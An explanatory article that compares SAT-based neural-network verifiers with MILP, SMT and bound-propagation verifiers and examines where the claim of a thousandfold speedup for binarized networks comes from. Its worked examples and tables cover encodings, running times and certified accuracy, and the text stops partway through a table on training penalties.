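# How to compare SAT-based neural-network verifiers fairly with other verifiers

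## What does a neural-network verifier do, and what makes one SAT-based?

A neural-network verifier is a program that either proves that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set or finds an input on which it does not. SAT-based verifiers do this using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether the variables of a Boolean formula can take values that make the formula true. They have a reputation for speed. For instance, *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports verification hundreds to thousands of times faster than a rival's, although the rival was working on a different kind of network.

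### One robustness query

An image classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, takes an image of 784 grey values between 0 and 1 and computes ten scores, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. Suppose it correctly classifies an image as a 7. A robustness query is the question of whether a small change to that image could change the answer. "Small" usually means that each grey value may change by at most ε, the perturbation radius, while staying between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, the allowed images fill a box in 784 dimensions, and there are too many to test one by one.

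Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the query as a search for a failure. If $x$ is the original image, $\lambda$ its correct label and $f_i$ the score for class $i$, the verifier looks for an image $x'$ in the box such that

$$f_\lambda(x') < \max_{\mu \neq \lambda} f_\mu(x').$$

If there is such an image, it is a counterexample, and the verifier returns "sat" along with the image. If there is none, the verifier returns "unsat" and the property holds. "Sat" means the property fails because the formula describes a violation of the property. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) follows the same convention. Its latest edition sets a time limit for every pair of network and property, because a run might otherwise go on for days (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th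 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. An exact verifier is both. Two small entries in the 2026 competition each lack one of these qualities. SuperSimple is incomplete. It searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack, then computes guaranteed ranges for the outputs, and returns "unknown" if neither step settles the query, so some queries stay unsettled however long it runs. SobolBox samples the input box, optimises from the most promising points, and reports unsat if the outputs it has computed stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes these unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since there could be a violation between the samples.

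Completeness allows statements about a whole test set. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and a proof for all the others. Its certified accuracy (the share of images both classified correctly and proved robust) is therefore 95.62%. Under a time limit, a complete verifier also leaves some queries undecided, but a longer limit will let it decide more of them.

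Even an exact verifier can be wrong about an ordinary network. The network's weights and activations are floating-point numbers, which computers round, while most verifiers reason about real arithmetic without rounding and do their own calculations in floating point. Jia and Rinard point out that this mismatch makes it possible to construct adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier has declared robust, which is one of their arguments for using networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic.

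### From a binarized neuron to a Boolean constraint

A binarized neural network (BNN) restricts its weights and activations to two values. BNNs were originally designed to save computation and memory. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites up to 58 times faster evaluation and 32 times less memory than for a real-valued network. BNNs are attractive for verification because they can be encoded without approximation. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first exact encoding of a BNN as a Boolean formula.

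Jia and Rinard's version goes neuron by neuron. Activations are 0 or 1, and weights are +1 or −1, or 0 where training has removed a connection. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, applies batch normalisation and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero. Batch normalisation rescales the sum using statistics collected during training. Once training is over those statistics are constants, so the whole operation amounts to multiplying by one number $k$ and adding another, $b$. The output $y$ is therefore 1 exactly when

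$$k\,(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n) + b \ge 0.$$

The trick is to get rid of the negative weights. For a variable that is 0 or 1, $-x$ equals $\neg x - 1$, where $\neg x$ ("not x") is 1 when $x$ is 0. If $m$ of the weights are −1, the weighted sum equals the number of true terms among the $x_j$ and $\neg x_j$, minus $m$. For positive $k$ the condition becomes

$$\text{number of true terms} \;\ge\; m - b/k,$$

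and since a count is a whole number, the right-hand side can go up to the next integer. For negative $k$ the inequality turns round, "at least" becomes "at most", and the bound goes down to the integer below. A condition of this form is a cardinality constraint. It is reified because another variable, here $y$, records whether it holds.

For example, a neuron might have three inputs with weights +1, −1 and +1, and batch-normalisation constants $k = 0.5$ and $b = -0.4$. One weight is negative, so $m = 1$, and the bound is $1 + 0.4/0.5 = 1.8$, which rounds up to 2. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when $x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3$ is at least 2. Readers can check this against the original arithmetic for all eight possible inputs.

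| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $0.5(x_1 - x_2 + x_3) - 0.4$ | $x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

The integer 2 has replaced the real-valued constants, which leaves the query's output and input conditions to encode. The output condition, "some other digit scores higher than 7", becomes a few more reified cardinality constraints joined by "or". For the input, Jia and Rinard round the grey values to fixed steps, so that the box around an image contains finitely many points. If a pixel may take the five values from 98 to 102 (in units of 1/255), they write it as 98 plus the number of true variables among four new ones. Extra clauses force the four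 to become true in order, which leaves five permitted patterns instead of sixteen. The complete formula is satisfiable exactly when the rounded box contains a counterexample.

### How a SAT solver searches

SAT solvers normally work on clauses, which are lists of variables or negated variables of which at least one must be true. The solver picks an undecided variable and guesses a value for it (branching). It then looks for clauses in which only one entry can still be true, makes that entry true, and repeats until nothing more follows (propagation). If every entry in some clause becomes false, the solver traces which guesses caused this and adds a clause that forbids that combination (clause learning). The search ends with sat when every variable has a value and no clause is false, and with unsat when a clause is false and there is no guess left to undo.

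*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) works through an example containing the neuron above. The neuron's output, $x_4$, must be false, and two clauses must hold, "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or $x_3$". The solver first guesses that $x_3$ is true. Since the output is false, at most one of $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $x_3$ may be true, so $x_1$ must be false and $x_2$ true. That breaks the first clause. The only guess was $x_3$, so the solver learns the clause "not $x_3$" and returns to the start. Now the second clause makes $x_1$ false, and the first then makes $x_2$ false. Every variable has a value, and the first row of the table confirms the output, so with these constraints alone the answer would be sat. But the paper's formula also requires an odd number of $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $\neg x_3$ to be true, and here two are. No guess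 remains to take back, so the answer is unsat.

### Translating the constraint or handling it natively

An ordinary SAT solver accepts only clauses, so a constraint such as "at least 2 of these 3" has to be translated into them. For the example neuron, six clauses are enough. Three ensure that if the output is true, no two terms are both false, and three ensure that if it is false, no two are both true. The same method would need about $2 \times 10^{29}$ clauses for a neuron with 100 inputs and a bound of 50. Practical encodings avoid this by adding auxiliary variables that keep a running count. In the sequential counter, which earlier BNN verifiers used, the number of extra variables and clauses is proportional to the number of inputs times the bound. That is manageable for one neuron, but Yang and colleagues note that formulas easily reach millions of variables and clauses for networks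 of only a few hundred neurons.

Besides being small, a good translation should let the solver's simple propagation step derive everything the constraint implies. *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints* (2026) calls this propagation completeness. With a propagation-complete encoding of "at most one of these is true", setting one variable to true immediately makes all the others false. Neurons need a constraint tied to an output variable. *Efficient Encodings of Conditional Cardinality Constraints* (2018) shows that most of the well-known encodings lose propagation completeness when this is done in the obvious way, by adding the output variable to every clause.

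The alternative is to build the constraint into the solver. Jia and Rinard did this in MiniSatCS, a modified version of MiniSat. For each neuron, it keeps counters of how many terms are already true or false. If the output is known and the count has reached its limit, the solver can infer the remaining terms. If enough terms are known, it can infer the output. One counter update replaces a long series of inferences through thousands of auxiliary clauses, and Jia and Rinard reported a speedup of more than a hundredfold over unmodified MiniSat. Pseudo-Boolean solvers are an intermediate option. They accept sums of Boolean variables with integer weights and can express a reified constraint as two inequalities. All of these tools would count as SAT-based or close to it, and the formula means the same thing in each, so a running time measures the performance of a particular encoding and solver,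 not of SAT in general.

### The rivals

Most other verifiers address real-valued networks with ReLU activations, where ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Tjeng and colleagues verify such networks with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. They first compute a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on a ReLU's input $x$. If $l \ge 0$, the output $y$ equals $x$, and if $u \le 0$, it is zero. Only an unstable ReLU, whose input range straddles zero, needs a 0/1 variable $a$, with the constraints $y \ge 0$, $y \ge x$, $y \le ua$ and $y \le x - l(1-a)$. These force $y = x$ when $a = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $a = 0$. A general-purpose solver then solves the resulting problem. Solving time depends heavily on how tight the bounds are. When Tjeng and colleagues computed them for all valid images instead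 of for the small box around the image in question, the mean solving time on one MNIST classifier rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines Boolean search with a solver for some branch of mathematics, here linear arithmetic. Reluplex and its successor Marabou are the best-known SMT-based verifiers. In Amir and colleagues' description of the method, every neuron's value is a variable. The verifier uses a version of the simplex algorithm to find values that satisfy all the linear equations, then repairs any ReLU whose output does not match its input. If a repair violates the equations, the verifier solves them again and repeats the process. If this does not converge, it splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases and tries each. Amir and colleagues extended the method to the sign function, so Marabou can also verify BNNs, including partly binarized networks,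 which are not easily encoded as SAT formulas.

Bound propagation with branch and bound computes guaranteed ranges layer by layer and splits the problem wherever the ranges are too loose to decide it. The leading example is α,β-CROWN, which does the propagation on graphics processors. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) includes a toy network small enough to work through by hand. The inputs are $p$ between −1 and 1 and $q$ between −2 and 2. The hidden neurons are $g = \text{ReLU}(-0.5p + 0.5q + 1)$ and $h = \text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, the output is $-g + h - 1$, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 0. The first pass gives $g \ge 0$ and $h \le 2$, so the output is at most 1, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier then splits on $h$. If $h$ is inactive, the output is at most −1, so the claim holds. If $h$ is active, then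 $p + q \ge 1$, so $q$ cannot be negative and $g$ is at least 0.5. This lowers the bound on the output only to 0.5, but it also shows that $g$ is active. The network is therefore the linear function $1.5p + 0.5q - 3$ on this part of the box, and its largest value is −0.5, so the claim holds after a single split.

### SAT-style search on real-valued networks

Duong and colleagues used that example to introduce NeuralSAT, which complicates the label "SAT-based". NeuralSAT verifies ordinary ReLU networks. It creates one Boolean variable per ReLU, true for active and false for inactive, and runs the SAT procedure of guessing, propagating and learning on these variables. After each guess, a second component uses linear programming and bound propagation to check whether the network could have the resulting pattern of active and inactive neurons and violate the property. In the toy network, NeuralSAT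 guesses that $h$ is inactive, finds a contradiction and learns the clause "$h$ is active". The bounds then force $g$ to be active, which leads to a second contradiction, so NeuralSAT returns unsat.

On two neurons, this is the same work as branch and bound. In larger searches, a clause learned in one part of the search can rule out branches elsewhere that plain branch and bound would have to visit. NeuralSAT can also restart a search that is going badly, for instance after 300 search nodes or 50 seconds, using a different order of guesses but keeping the clauses it has learned. Duong and colleagues argue that earlier SMT verifiers such as Reluplex lost most of the benefit of clause learning because they had moved the case splits out of the Boolean part.

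The term "SAT-based" covers two different kinds of tool. MiniSatCS encodes the entire network in the formula, so a satisfying assignment is itself a counterexample. NeuralSAT uses the formula only to track which neurons are on or off. It does the heavy arithmetic outside the formula, using much the same methods as α,β-CROWN. We can therefore infer very little about the speed of one tool from the speed of the other.

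The line between SAT-based verifiers and their rivals has also blurred. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, to Marabou. α,β-CROWN now records combinations of ReLU phases that it has proved impossible and excludes them from the rest of the search, which is effectively clause learning. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) runs a SAT solver inside both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, on facts of the form "if this neuron is active, that one must be too". For real-valued networks, "SAT-based" is probably best read as a matter of degree.

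### Why running time is the yardstick

Two exact verifiers given the same query and unlimited time must return the same verdict, but they can differ in how long they take. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* that verification is NP-complete even for common robustness properties, which means that every known exact method needs exponential time in the worst case. A network with 50 unstable ReLUs has about $10^{15}$ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Verifiers are useful because they rarely have to visit more than a tiny fraction of such patterns, and that fraction depends on both the query and the tool. Comparisons therefore usually measure running time and the number of queries solved within a time limit.

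Solving times vary widely even on a single network. Jia and Rinard ran MiniSatCS on 40 MNIST images with one small convolutional BNN and a one-hour limit per run. The median solving time was 4.3 seconds and the mean was 756 seconds. Six of the 40 runs hit the limit, and they account for 540 seconds of the mean. Without the limit, the mean would have been higher by an unknown amount.

Solving times vary partly because many queries need hardly any search. On the MNIST classifier in Tjeng and colleagues' timing test, the median number of search nodes was zero because the bounds alone were enough to decide the query. When a counterexample exists, a lucky guess can end the run early, but an unsat answer requires the solver to rule out every case. Solving time also depends on the radius ε. For one of Jia and Rinard's BNNs, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the mean solving time more than a hundredfold,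 with the same network and solver. MiniSatCS and NeuralSAT also choose some of their guesses at random, so the same query can take a different amount of time on each run.

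## Where does the claim that SAT-based verification is far faster come from?

The figure of "hundreds to thousands of times" comes from a single table in Jia and Rinard's 2020 paper. The table compares BNNs with ordinary ReLU networks that have the same layout of layers. Jia and Rinard trained and verified the BNNs with EEV, a system that combines their solver MiniSatCS with several training methods. The ReLU networks were verified with Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier, but Jia and Rinard copied those results from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, a 2018 paper by Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues that shows how to train ReLU networks that are easier to verify.

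### The comparison

The networks classify MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The small layout has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units before the output. The large one has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units. Solving time was limited to 120 seconds per image on both sides of the comparison. The times below are means per image, and the ratios are rounded to the nearest ten.

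| Task | Layout | BNN time (s) | ReLU time (s) | Ratio | BNN certified accuracy | ReLU certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | small | 0.0162 | 5.47 | 340 | 89.29% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | large | 0.1115 | 157.01 | 1,410 | 91.68% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | small | 0.0146 | 7.12 | 490 | 66.42% | 80.68% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | large | 0.1179 | 203.84 | 1,730 | 77.59% | 59.6% |
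| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | small | 0.0271 | 66.08 | 2,440 | 26.13% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | large | 0.1750 | 365.85 | 2,090 | 30.49% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | small | 0.0327 | 60.67 | 1,860 | 18.93% | 20.27% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | large | 0.1781 | 421.86 | 2,370 | 22.55% | 19.8% |

Jia and Rinard use the unrounded times to calculate total speedups of 338 to 2,441 times. Total time is the sum of build time, spent turning the network and image into a formula or a MILP problem, and solve time, spent running the solver. The speedups in solve time alone range from 109 times (the large MNIST network at ε = 0.1) to 15,897 times (the small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255).

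In every row, build time makes up at least 94% of the total BNN time and at least 61% of the total ReLU time. In the second row, the MILP verifier took 156.74 seconds to build the problem and 0.27 seconds to solve it, so the ratio of 1,410 mainly reflects a difference in build time.

The MILP side is slow at this because it has to compute the ranges of the ReLU inputs afresh for every image. Xiao and colleagues used the verifier's default method, which solves linear programs to get tight ranges. They mention that simple interval arithmetic would have been quicker but would have given looser ranges. EEV needs only one pass over the weights, and it can reuse a network's encoding for other images. This is an advantage of the BNN encoding, but it isn't evidence of how fast either solver searches.

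The BNNs have lower certified accuracy in six of the eight rows, by between 1 and 20 percentage points, although Jia and Rinard describe it as comparable "in most cases". The gap is widest on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the small ReLU network is provably robust on 45.93% of the test images and the small BNN correctly classifies only 46.58% of them even without perturbation. A reviewer of their paper also called the BNNs' accuracy "sometimes significantly lower" and suggested trying larger BNNs, since there was so much time to spare.

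The BNN may not be the more robust network in the two rows where it is ahead, because a timeout by the MILP verifier counts as not certified. For the large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the MILP verifier timed out on 24.1% of the images. Xiao and colleagues report that this network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 59.6% to 83.7%, a range that includes the BNN's 77.59%. For the large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the range is 19.8% to 25.2%, and the BNN is at 22.55%. A BNN that can be verified completely does have the advantage that its owner knows its exact robust accuracy.

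### What else differed

The verifier was one of several things that differed between the two sides. The most basic difference was the number format, since even when two networks had the same layout, one was binarized and the other computed with floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard could not have run both verifiers on both kinds of network. A SAT solver cannot take a floating-point network, and they note that the existing verifiers for real-valued networks could not handle the BNN's sign function. They cite earlier work in which a straightforward MILP encoding of a BNN was slower to solve than the SAT encoding. This suggests that SAT has some advantage on BNNs, but it does not show that SAT is thousands of times faster.

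Each side had also trained its networks to suit its own verifier, and training alone can change verification time by orders of magnitude. Xiao and colleagues pushed weights towards zero, removed ReLUs that rarely switched, and penalised ReLUs that might switch within the allowed box. Jia and Rinard masked out weights evenly across layers and, for the large networks, penalised high bounds in the cardinality constraints. They also changed how gradients pass through the sign function, to make the networks more robust. When a NeurIPS reviewer of their paper treated the solver as the main contribution, Jia and Rinard replied that the reported numbers depended on the solver and the training methods working together, so by their own account the speedup can't be credited to the SAT solver alone.

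The machines were different too. Xiao and colleagues ran Gurobi 7.5.2, a commercial MILP solver, on networked computers with 2.20 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 8 to 32 GB of memory, and spread the solving over eight cores. Jia and Rinard used a workstation with a 24-core AMD Threadripper processor and 128 GiB of memory. The hardware difference probably matters little next to a factor of 338, and MiniSat, on which MiniSatCS is based, uses only one core for each query. The copied results also contain one small error, giving the build time for the small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 as 38.34 seconds instead of 38.84.

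Papers outside SAT-based verification also copy a competing verifier's times from its own paper. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced part of what is now α,β-CROWN, claims a speedup of three orders of magnitude over a verifier called SDP-FO. It uses SDP-FO's published times because SDP-FO needs more than 20 hours per example. But that comparison at least used the same networks for both verifiers.

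Xiao and colleagues tested their large networks on only the first 1,000 of the 10,000 test images because verification was slow. A certified accuracy of 41.4% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller sample cannot explain the 11-point gap on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

### What rounding does to the input

The least visible difference is in the input. EEV's networks round every pixel to a multiple of a fixed step $s$ before doing anything else:

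$$x^{q} = s \cdot \text{round}(x/s).$$

The step could be as fine as 1/255, which would keep every grey value of an ordinary image. For the networks in the table, Jia and Rinard chose 0.61 on MNIST and 0.064 on CIFAR-10, both slightly more than twice the largest ε they planned to test. They reasoned that a robust network should ignore differences smaller than that, and they found that the choice of step did not noticeably affect test accuracy.

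With a step of 0.61, a grey value below 0.305 becomes 0, one between 0.305 and 0.915 becomes 0.61, and anything higher becomes 1.22, so the network receives only three shades. At ε = 0.3, a pixel can move over a range of at most 0.6. The two thresholds are 0.61 apart, so that range can contain only one of them, and the pixel can take at most two rounded values. A black pixel always rounds to 0, because it can only rise to 0.3, just below the first threshold.

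Jia and Rinard's paper gives two versions of the formula, one that rounds to the nearest multiple and one that rounds down. Rounding down leaves two shades, with a single threshold at 0.61. The next table shows what four pixels can become under each version at ε = 0.3.

| Original grey value | Allowed range | Possible values, rounding to nearest | Possible values, rounding down |
|---|---|---|---|
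| 0 (black) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 or 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 or 0.61 | 0 or 0.61 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 to 1 | 0.61 or 1.22 | 0.61 |

About four in five MNIST pixels are black, so for a typical digit only about 150 of the 784 pixels can change, each between two values. The MILP verifier had to handle a continuous range for all 784. The SAT query still covers up to $2^{150}$ possible inputs, so it is not trivial, but the solver starts with far fewer variables.

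On CIFAR-10 the step is about 16.3/255. At ε = 8/255, each colour value again has at most two possible results. At ε = 2/255, a value can move over a range of only 4/255, about a quarter of the step. If colour values are spread fairly evenly, about three quarters of the 3,072 inputs are too far from a threshold for their results to change.

EEV's proofs are still valid because the rounding is part of the network, so a proof covers every image in the original box. Rounding can also hurt the BNN. A colour value that crosses a threshold jumps by about 16/255, eight times the change the attacker was allowed to make, which may be one reason the BNNs do poorly at this radius. It is unclear how much of the speedup comes from rounding, but a rounding step could also be put in front of a ReLU network, and Xiao and colleagues' networks had none.

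### Why someone might choose the BNN anyway

One answer to all these objections is that they don't matter to someone who wants to deploy a classifier with a guarantee. That person can choose the network as well as the verifier, and may reasonably prefer a network that can be checked in milliseconds, so the right comparison is of each network together with its verifier. Jia and Rinard word their main claim to fit this, comparing BNNs with real-valued networks "of the same architectures on the same tasks".

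At the mean times in the table, checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255 takes half an hour for the large BNN and about seven weeks for the large ReLU network. A developer can repeat a half-hour check after every change to the network. Jia and Rinard also used the verifier during training. In the last ten epochs, it found counterexamples for images on which a gradient-based attack had failed, and this raised the large BNN's certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 20.08% to 22.55%.

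Fast checks also make it possible to verify more complicated systems. Jia and Rinard combined the small and large MNIST networks into a classifier that rejects an image whenever the two disagree. At ε = 0.3, an attacker could fool the combination on 17.21% of images, compared with 22.41% for the large network alone, and the mean solve time was 0.003 seconds. Yang and colleagues add that methods for BNNs can count how many inputs break a property, which methods for more general networks cannot do.

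Floating-point error can undermine proofs about real-valued networks. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in practice that an attacker can exploit this error, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. According to *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), they started from synthetic images, and the resulting inputs lay outside the certified radius of the real test image. The 2022 study found violations within the certified radius of unaltered test images, which makes the concern more practical. BNNs avoid this problem, but their verifiers can still have bugs. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard proof formats for SAT solvers do not support the constraints MiniSatCS handles natively, so its unsat answers cannot be checked independently without new tools.

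This is a good case for BNNs where the accuracies are close. It is weaker on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where someone choosing a BNN would give up between a quarter and almost half of the certified images to save time on a check before deployment. That person also has no reason to insist on the same layout or on exact verification. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues listed a CIFAR-10 network by Eric Wong and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 53.89% at ε = 2/255, well above both the Xiao group's own networks and the later BNNs. Wong's group had trained it to suit a fast verification method that is sound but incomplete. The MILP results were a fair comparison for an exact verifier, but they were not the best alternative available to someone choosing a network to deploy.

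Jia and Rinard have also stated the claim without its qualifications. On the page for their code, they describe their results as "several orders of magnitude faster compared to previous verification results", without mentioning in that sentence that the previous results were for another kind of network. The meta-reviewer of their paper accepted the comparison with earlier BNN verifiers, but thought that claiming a speedup over applicable solvers in general would need more thorough benchmarking.

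### How the other side has moved

The MILP times date from 2018. The closest newer result for a comparable network is in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), which describes an extension of α,β-CROWN. On a small, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, the extended version proved robustness for 49.0% of the images, and no verifier could have proved more than 50.0%. It took 4.26 seconds per image on average, apparently counting only the images it verified. Verifying the small ReLU network in Jia and Rinard's table took 66 seconds at the same radius.

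The 4.26-second result comes from a different network and a verifier that uses a graphics processor, so it may not carry over to the original comparison. If it did, the ratio for that row would fall from 2,440 to about 160. A drop of this size is plausible because 53 of the 66 seconds were build time, spent largely on computing ranges with linear programs. Fast bound propagation is now used instead.

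Certified accuracy has moved further. For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark based on six real-valued networks from certified training, which builds guaranteed output bounds into the training objective. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results, including those for two networks for TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

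| Task | Network | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

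At ε = 2/255, the best certified accuracy here is more than twice the large BNN's 30.49%. It is also higher than the plain test accuracy of every CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 comparison, binarized or not. At ε = 8/255, the gap is smaller, 35.49% against 22.55%. These networks are bigger than the ones Jia and Rinard used, and a bigger BNN might also do better. But Yang and colleagues, who work on BNNs, concede that bound propagation scales to much larger networks than SAT-style methods do.

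The newer networks are slow to verify, and Kaulen calls complete verification a major bottleneck for further progress with them. On the first network in the table, the time spent on the 658 timeouts alone averages 66 seconds per image over the whole test set, whereas the large BNN needed 0.175 seconds per image in total. A BNN may therefore still be hundreds of times quicker to verify, but with fewer than half as many images certified.

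## What must be held fixed before two running times can be compared?

The 2020 comparison of BNNs with ReLU networks fixed the dataset, the radius and the layout of layers, and let almost everything else vary. Whether that is enough depends on the question, because finding out which verifier is faster requires tighter controls than finding a classifier with a guarantee.

### Three designs

The strictest design gives several verifiers the same trained weights and the same queries. If the machines and time limits also match, any difference in running time comes from the verifiers. VNN-COMP works this way. The result holds only for the kind of network tested, because a verifier can do well on networks trained one way and badly on others. Xiao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two research groups each had their own training method and incomplete verifier. Each group's verifier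 could prove robustness for very few images (less than 10% in the case with a reported figure) on a network trained by the other group. Tests on only one of the two networks would have favoured the verifier that network was trained for.

A looser design fixes the layout, the data and the training budget but lets the number format differ. Each side then needs its own training method and its own verifier, so the running times measure whole pipelines. Such a comparison can support a statement like "with this layout, the BNN pipeline is 300 times faster and certifies a share of images 5 percentage points lower", but it doesn't show which part of the pipeline causes the difference. Jia and Rinard's comparison comes closest to this design, although the training budgets were not equal. Fixing the layout also doesn't equalize memory, since a BNN that used as much memory as the other network could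 have many more weights.

The loosest design fixes only the dataset, the radius and the test images, and lets each side build its best pipeline with any network. A single running time is then meaningless, because a side can verify faster by choosing a less accurate network. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image as a frog is provably robust and takes no time to verify, but its certified accuracy is only 10%. This design therefore needs a plot of certified accuracy against verification time, with several networks from each side.

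### One layout, one solver, two training methods

Using the same architecture is a weak control, even when both networks are BNNs. Jia and Rinard trained the small convolutional layout on MNIST using two methods of removing connections. Ternary quantisation, the earlier method, sets a weight to zero when its magnitude falls below a threshold. BinMask, their replacement, switches each weight on or off with a separate mask value that training adjusts independently. They then ran MiniSatCS on 40 test images for each network at ε = 0.1.

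| | Ternary quantisation | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% |
| Zero weights, whole network | 81% | 84% |
| Zero weights, first convolutional layer | 16% | 91% |
| Zero weights, second convolutional layer | 40% | 90% |
| Zero weights, hidden fully connected layer | 84% | 83% |
| Zero weights, output layer | 36% | 92% |
| Mean solve time | 756 s | 0.002 s |
| Longest solve time | 3,600 s (the limit) | 0.007 s |
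| Certified accuracy on the 40 images | 0% | 52% |

The two networks have similar test accuracy and total sparsity (the share of weights that are zero), yet their mean solve times differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. Total sparsity doesn't reveal the difference because it mostly reflects the hidden fully connected layer, which holds about 94% of the weights. A convolutional layer has few weights but applies them at many positions in the image, and each position is a separate neuron with its own cardinality constraint. In this layout, the convolutional layers contain 4,704 of the 4,804 hidden neurons.

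The layer sparsities therefore produce formulas of very different sizes. A neuron in the first layer has 16 inputs, of which it uses on average about 13 in the ternary network and between one and two in the BinMask network. In the second layer, the averages are about 154 and 26 out of 256. In total, the constraints contain roughly 309,000 terms for the ternary network and 71,000 for the BinMask network. This fourfold difference is far smaller than the difference in running time, but search time can grow exponentially with the number of interacting variables.

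The last row of the table shows that the solver proved none of the MNIST images robust on the ternary network and about half of them on the BinMask network. The two sets of queries therefore had different answers, which may explain some of the difference in solve time. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, neither network had a provably robust image among the 40, and no run reached the limit. BinMask still cut the mean solve time from 0.267 to 0.003 seconds, at about the same test accuracy, so the different answers can't be the whole explanation for the speedup on MNIST.

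The comparison also depends on which property of the networks is matched. For networks trained to resist attacks at ε = 0.3, Jia and Rinard could not make a ternary network equal the BinMask network in both accuracy and sparsity, so they trained two. The one with matching accuracy took 187 seconds per image on average, and the one with matching sparsity took 0.005 seconds but was almost 5 points less accurate. BinMask took 0.001 seconds, which is more than 100,000 times faster than the first and about five times faster than the second.

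### Why low cardinality bounds help

Balanced sparsity did not make the large layout faster to solve. With ordinary training on MNIST, the mean solve time was 2,522 seconds for the ternary network and 2,595 seconds for the BinMask network, and about two thirds of the runs on each network hit the one-hour limit. Jia and Rinard attribute this to the bounds in the cardinality constraints, which averaged 115 and 119.

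A low bound helps because it keeps the sequential-counter translation small and lets a solver that handles the constraint natively draw conclusions sooner. If a neuron's constraint is "at most 3 of these 200 terms are true", the solver can determine the output as soon as four terms are true, but with a bound of 100 it may need 101. An extreme bound also makes the output predictable. If 100 terms were independent coin tosses, at least 50 would be true 54% of the time, whereas at least 3 would be true almost always.

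Jia and Rinard therefore added a penalty to the training objective for every bound $b$ above 5:

$$\eta \, \max(b - 5,\ 0).$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the strength. The next table gives the effect on large BNNs trained to resist attacks, again with MiniSatCS and 40 images.

| Task | $\eta$ | Mean bound | Mean solve time (s) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 | 98.88% |
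| | 0.00001 | 4.3 | 32.8 | 97.37% |
| | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 | 96.97% |
| | 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 | 96.26% |
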